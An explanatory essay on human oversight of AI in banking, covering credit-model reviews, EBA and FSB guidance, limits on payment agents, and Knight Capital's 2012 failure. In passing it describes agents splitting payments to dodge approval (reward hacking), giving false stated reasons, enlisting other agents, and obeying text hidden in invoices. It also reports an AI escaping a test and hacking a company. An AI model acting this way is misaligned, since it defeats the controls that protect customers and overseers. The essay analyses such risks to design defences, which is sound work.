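Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then examine this evidence, and the agency could use the algorithm only after democratic approval.

A supervisor could ask banks for the same evidence, although they are not public bodies and a public vote on each credit model would be impractical. Before launching a model, a bank could repeat the Joint Research Centre's experiment with its own officers and old loan files, including some recommendations that it knew to be discriminatory. If officers accepted these as readily as sound ones, the bank could not present their review as a safeguard and would have to correct the AI or change how officers work. The AI Act requires that people can oversee the system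 effectively and that those who do so are competent, but it does not require such a trial.

Green's evidence is weaker against reviews in which the applicant can speak. The professionals in the experiment saw the same facts as the AI and could not ask anyone a question. An applicant who contests a refusal can supply facts missing from the data, such as the court's letter showing that the lawsuit against the bakery is over. The reviewer then only has to recognise that the AI lacked an important fact, which doesn't require being better than the AI at predicting defaults.

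The case for contestability doesn't depend only on accuracy. *Better together*, an article on human oversight in the AI Act, connects human intervention with fairness, citing SCHUFA and an earlier CJEU ruling on airline passenger data. People may reasonably want someone to hear their side before a decision seriously affects them, even if that person upholds it.

A hearing can also bring back the reviewer's prejudices. In the experiment, professionals were less likely to choose applicants from the other country, and a face-to-face meeting might strengthen this preference. The bank could reduce this risk by asking reviewers to base a reversal on something a colleague can check, such as a payslip or the court's letter, rather than on whether the applicant seemed trustworthy.

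The main limit is how few people a hearing reaches. Let h be the share of wrong refusals that turn on a fact the applicant could supply, k the share of those applicants who contest, and m the share of their cases in which the reviewer corrects the mistake. The share of wrong refusals that the bank corrects is then

h·k·m

If half the wrong refusals turn on such a fact, 10% of those applicants contest and the reviewer gets 80% of their cases right, the bank corrects only 4% of its wrong refusals. If the bank instead sent every applicant the main reason before refusing her and asked whether it was mistaken, and half of them replied, the share would rise to 20%. This would put the explanation that the CJEU requires into practice while the applicant can still use it. Finding the other 80% of wrong refusals would still require the kind of testing Green proposes.

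### Where the European Banking Authority wants people

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes rules for banks operating in the EU, wants people to check AI credit assessments. Ruta Merkeviciute, its head of digital finance, said in a 2026 interview that these checks should happen at many points in a chain of AI processes, not only at the end, according to The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*. She added that more complex models need more human control, so that bankers can explain the results to customers and regulators. Her remarks are not a new rule, but the EBA was meeting national authorities to make sure banks provide enough oversight.

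Early checks make sense when one AI's output becomes another's input. Suppose one system reads an applicant's bank statements, a second estimates what she can afford and a third recommends a decision. If the first system mistakes a transfer from her savings for income, an officer can catch this by comparing the figure with the statement. An officer who checks only at the end would see just a plausible recommendation. But extra checks can also introduce errors. If three reviewers in a row each wrongly change 2% of the correct results they see, together they spoil almost 6%. Banks should therefore place early checks where an officer can compare a figure with a document.

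Banks also need staff to do this work. The Business Times reports that HSBC was considering cutting around 20,000 jobs on the assumption that AI would let it shrink its middle and back offices, where staff do many routine checks. A bank that cuts these staff before testing how many errors they catch may have too few people left to carry out the checks the EBA wants.

The EBA accepts much more automation in fraud detection and identity checks. Alain Otaegui, one of its policy experts, said that banks should still keep "some minimum level of human on the loop" to monitor these systems. Merkeviciute is concerned that AI can flag honest customers as fraudsters. The AI Act's high-risk category for credit scoring excludes fraud detection, so if a bank's software freezes an honest customer's account, she may have to rely on Article 22 to get a person to look at her case.

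## AI agents in finance and the limits placed on them

An AI agent can pay the wrong company and start its next task before anyone checks the payment, whereas a person can still reverse an AI's wrongful loan refusal before it has had much effect. If a person had to approve every action, the agent would save little work, so banks need limits that work even when nobody is monitoring the agent.

Suppose a food wholesaler uses an AI agent from its bank to pay suppliers' invoices. The agent reads each invoice, matches it with the delivery record, looks up the supplier's account number, sends the money and updates the wholesaler's accounts. One morning a thief posing as a flour mill emails a new account number, and the agent reads the email and sends $1,800 to that account. If the AI had only drafted payments, a clerk would have had a chance to notice the new number before the money was sent.

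The error then passes into other systems and causes problems that recovering the $1,800 would not fix. The accounts show the mill's invoice as settled, and the agent saves the thief's number for future invoices. The unpaid mill stops delivering, so the stock software orders flour elsewhere at a higher price.

In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities but can't bind them, described the risks of AI agents in a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. An agent can take hundreds of steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them. If tasks have 200 steps, each with an independent 0.1% chance of error, about 18% of the tasks will contain at least one error. The FSB adds that as the use of agents grows, people can't realistically monitor their decisions in real time, and that several agents may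 interact in ways nobody foresaw.

### What British firms let agents do

In October 2026 the Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth AI survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*. They received 196 responses, but most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that answered the full survey. According to a legal summary of the FCA's recent work, 80% of these firms had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out.

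According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), only 2% of firms surveyed, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments. The wholesaler's agent would therefore be unusual.

The survey covers only the firms that took part, and firms with little interest in AI may have been less likely to complete it. Even if the 105 firms had been a random sample, a count of two would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 0.2% to nearly 7%. The mix of firms and the scope of the questions have also changed since the 2024 survey. The number of firms is a poor guide to how many customers agents could affect, because the ten largest users had 62% of all the AI systems that respondents rated as highly material.

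A global survey found fewer firms using agents. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) says 52% of firms were experimenting with them. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, apparently describing the same survey, says about 21% had gone beyond the pilot stage. Some of the difference may come from what firms count as an agent, since the word covers both a coding assistant and a program that moves money.

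The British survey also shows how much firms depend on vendors. Lewis Silkin reports that outside companies supplied 39% of all AI systems and 53% of the highly material ones. Firms described many of their cloud providers as critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving one. Contract negotiations increasingly cover audit rights, model updates and liability, but a firm still has to use its right to check the vendor. An untested exit plan also makes an agent harder to stop, because staff may hesitate to switch it off if they don't know how to pay suppliers without it.

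### From "synthetic employees" to approval triggers

The FSB's June draft listed practices firms could choose from and set no binding standard. It suggested banning agents from some actions, requiring human approval for others, and denying agents direct access to payment systems. Payments above a certain value, for example, might need approval from one or two people. The draft also suggested that firms investigate when staff approve everything an agent recommends, which can be a sign that they aren't really reviewing the recommendations.

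The draft also suggested that firms with many agents adapt their human-resources controls to treat them as "synthetic employees". This makes some sense, because an agent, like a new employee, should have a named supervisor and access only to the systems it needs. But an agent differs from a clerk, who may phone the supplier about an odd payment and has a job to lose. An agent can also repeat the same mistake hundreds of times in an hour.

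The FSB dropped the phrase from its final text of 15 October. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the text instead says firms should recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes another warning, that agents' capabilities may change when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. For example, a bank that tested the payment agent before it could read email would not have learned how it would respond to the thief.

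The final text also calls more intensive oversight "critical" in higher-risk uses and recommends that firms set clear, risk-based approval triggers, which are preset conditions under which an agent must stop and get a person's consent. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) explains that the intensity of oversight should depend on how important and risky the use is, and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the AI is. The change from the draft is mostly one of emphasis, since the draft had said much the same and already included approval at "appropriate checkpoints" in its list of possible steps.

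CNA reports that the FSB attributed its stronger advice to comments on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve. CNA also notes that policymakers had become more worried after OpenAI's AI escaped a controlled test in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026) shows that trade bodies for banks and insurers were among those who commented on the draft. One of them, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), supported most of the practices but wanted them to stay flexible. GFMA (2026) asked the FSB to avoid suggesting that every use of AI needs human oversight. For low-risk uses, it argued, automated alerts and independent tests may work better than manual checks that add nothing. The argument is sound, although GFMA's members would save money from lighter oversight. Approval triggers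 are consistent with it because they also define when an agent can act without asking.

GFMA also complained that firms can't manage risks that vendors don't tell them about, and that some firms lack the bargaining power to demand better terms. Each large AI provider has its own safety controls, so a firm that uses several providers must set up its protections separately for each. A bank therefore has good reason to put the most important limits in its own payment system, where they apply no matter which model the agent runs on.

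### Limits for the wholesaler's agent

The bank could write "never pay more than $2,000 without approval" into the agent's instructions, but the agent might misread the rule, or text hidden in an invoice might cause the agent to ignore it. With a hard limit, the payment system rejects any unapproved payment above that amount, whatever the agent has concluded. The OCC's framework puts autonomous payments in its most critical tier, so an American bank would have to expect questions about which kind of limit it used.

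| Control | Setting for the wholesaler | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted payees | The agent can pay only accounts on a list that it can't edit | It pays a listed supplier too much |
| Approval triggers | A clerk must approve payments over $2,000, repeated invoices and new account numbers | The clerk approves without looking |
| Spending limit | At most $20,000 a day without approval | Losses stay just under the limit |
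| Log | The bank records what the agent read, did and paid in a file the agent can't change | Nobody reads the file |
| Stop control | The clerk or the bank can cut the agent's access to the payment system | Nobody is on duty to use it |
| Recovery | Payments wait two hours before the money leaves | Nobody notices the error in time |

The list of permitted payees would have prevented the $1,800 loss, because the agent would have had to ask the clerk to add the new account. She could then have called the mill on the number printed on an old invoice, since a reply to the email would have gone to the thief.

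If the clerk approves the new account anyway, the bank can use the log to find every other payment that relied on the same email. The log should record the agent's actions as well as its stated reasons, which may not be the real ones. The FSB's draft also recommends looking for signs that an agent is going beyond its task, such as opening customer records it doesn't need.

A stop control should take away the agent's access, since a message asking it to stop relies on the faulty agent to obey. It also has to hold the payments already in the queue. After that, someone at the wholesaler has to pay the urgent bills by hand, reopen the mill's invoice, delete the false account number and cancel the order for extra flour. The bank and the wholesaler should agree before launch which of them bears the loss.

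### What a lower threshold costs

An approval takes up the clerk's time and delays the payment. The earlier condition for when review pays applies here too, with the amount of the payment, A, as the loss. A correct payment that the clerk wrongly blocks arrives late but isn't lost, so that cost belongs in c, the cost of one approval. If e is again the share of errors and d the share of them that the clerk catches, approval is worth its cost when

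A × e × d > c

so the best threshold is c / (e × d).

If 0.5% of payments are wrong, the clerk catches 60% of the wrong ones she sees, and each approval costs $10, the threshold should be about $3,300. The table shows the results of other thresholds, assuming the wholesaler makes 1,000 payments a month, worth $670,000 in total. Of the 1,000 payments, 800 are under $500 (averaging $200), 150 are between $500 and $2,000 (averaging $1,000), 40 are between $2,000 and $10,000 (averaging $4,000), and 10 are over $10,000 (averaging $20,000).

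| Approval needed | Approvals a month | Cost of approvals | Expected loss from wrong payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | $0 | $3,350 | $3,350 |
| Above $10,000 | 10 | $100 | $2,750 | $2,850 |
| Above $2,000 | 50 | $500 | $2,270 | $2,770 |
| Above $500 | 200 | $2,000 | $1,820 | $3,820 |
| Always | 1,000 | $10,000 | $1,340 | $11,340 |

A $2,000 threshold is the cheapest of these options. The last row overstates how well full review works, since a clerk with 1,000 payments to approve would probably catch fewer errors than one with 50. A higher cost of delay raises the threshold. If each approval cost $50 because the delay lost suppliers' discounts for prompt payment, the formula would give a threshold of about $16,700.

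The risk also depends on more than the amount. If one in five requests to change an account number were fraudulent, the same formula would put the threshold for those payments at about $83. A single threshold for all payments would be far too high for these and too low for the mill's ordinary invoices, which is a practical reason to base triggers on risk.

### How small payments get past a large limit

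A thief who knows about the $2,000 approval threshold can avoid it by splitting a false $30,000 invoice into 20 invoices for $1,500 each. Money launderers similarly split cash deposits to stay below the amount that banks must report.

The agent might split payments even when no thief is involved. If its goal is to pay invoices on time and approval takes a day, it can avoid the wait by dividing a $6,000 invoice into four payments. The FSB's draft calls this kind of shortcut reward hacking. The invoice may be genuine, but the clerk no longer gets to check it.

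The weakness is worse when an agent works quickly, since one that sent $1,999 every minute could pay out $119,940 in an hour without setting off the trigger. The daily limit of $20,000 would stop it after ten payments. The limit has to cover all the wholesaler's agents together to be effective, because ten agents with separate $20,000 limits could lose $200,000 in a day.

Slow losses are harder to stop. The wholesaler's ordinary payments below $2,000 come to about $14,800 a day, so false payments of $5,000 a day would usually fit under the limit. Over 21 working days they would add up to $105,000. Lowering the limit would block genuine payments on busy days. A better defence is for someone to compare the total paid to each supplier each month with what it delivered.

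### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The financial industry has already had to control software that acts too fast for people to review. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its software followed fixed instructions and was not AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, described what went wrong in its 2013 order against the firm.

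Knight had installed new trading code on its servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old function, and on the eighth server it still did. The old function no longer tracked how many shares it had already traded, and it kept sending orders. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 397 million shares.

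The average trade was for about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each order would have stopped almost nothing, but a limit on the total would have worked. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to the software that sent the orders. By the end, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold another $3.15 billion that it didn't own.

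Warnings and attempts to stop the software failed as well. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which switched on the old function there too. Banks should therefore test their stop controls before they need them.

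SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to a market to have controls that block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits before they reach the market. The controls must also reject orders that look like errors because of their price or size, or because they duplicate other orders. The broker must manage the controls directly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule. The SEC fined Knight Capital $12 million in its first case under the rule.

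A payment agent needs the same kind of automatic limit, which must apply to the total as well as to each action and be outside the agent's control. Knight's software only repeated one mistake, but an AI agent that meets a limit may try to get round it by splitting a payment or asking another agent to send it. A bank therefore has to consider every way its agents can move money.

Limits at one firm also can't prevent many firms' agents from selling at the same moment. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank is working with other countries' authorities to understand how agents might affect trading, and that its tests will focus on such herding. In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall, then a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading systems based on deep learning might learn to profit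 by amplifying a shock. He wanted firms to test these systems alongside one another and constrain them with closely monitored risk limits.

### When the agent belongs to the customer

The wholesaler's bank chose its own agent and could set limits on it. A personal agent acts for a consumer, whose bank may know nothing about the agent's instructions. On 30 October 2026 the FCA and Britain's competition, communications and data-protection regulators, which together form the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, issued a statement on personal agents.

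The FCA followed this with guidance in November, as The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports. It says firms should work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. It also asks firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent, and what they might owe if they do.

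Suppose a customer tells her agent to book a cheap flight to Rome, and it buys a non-refundable £180 ticket for the wrong week. She authorised the agent but didn't want this payment. The bank sees only a valid request to pay an airline, so it can't check whether the date is right. The bank could let her limit the agent to, for example, one payment of up to £200 to an airline before Friday. This would cap her loss but wouldn't stop the agent from booking the wrong week.

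A company that supplies such an agent may need the FCA's authorisation if the agent makes payments, arranges credit or gives financial advice, even if the company calls itself a technology provider. The FCA also plans to work with AI companies and other regulators on a framework for agents' identity, the authority people delegate to them, and accountability for the agents' actions.

### The missing record of failures

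There appears to be no reliable public account of an AI agent causing a serious loss at a bank or investment firm. The closest documented example with real money comes from *Project Vend* (2025), a small experiment in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a shop in its office. For a time, Claude told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up. The model used is now old.

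The lack of known cases is weak evidence that agents are safe with money, because few firms let them make payments and a bank that loses money through an agent has little reason to announce it. The Paypers reports that the FCA now wants firms' incident reports to cover significant AI failures and near-misses. A near-miss can be as informative as a loss. If the wholesaler's bank blocked the payment to the false flour mill and reported it, other banks could search their own agents' logs for the same account number.
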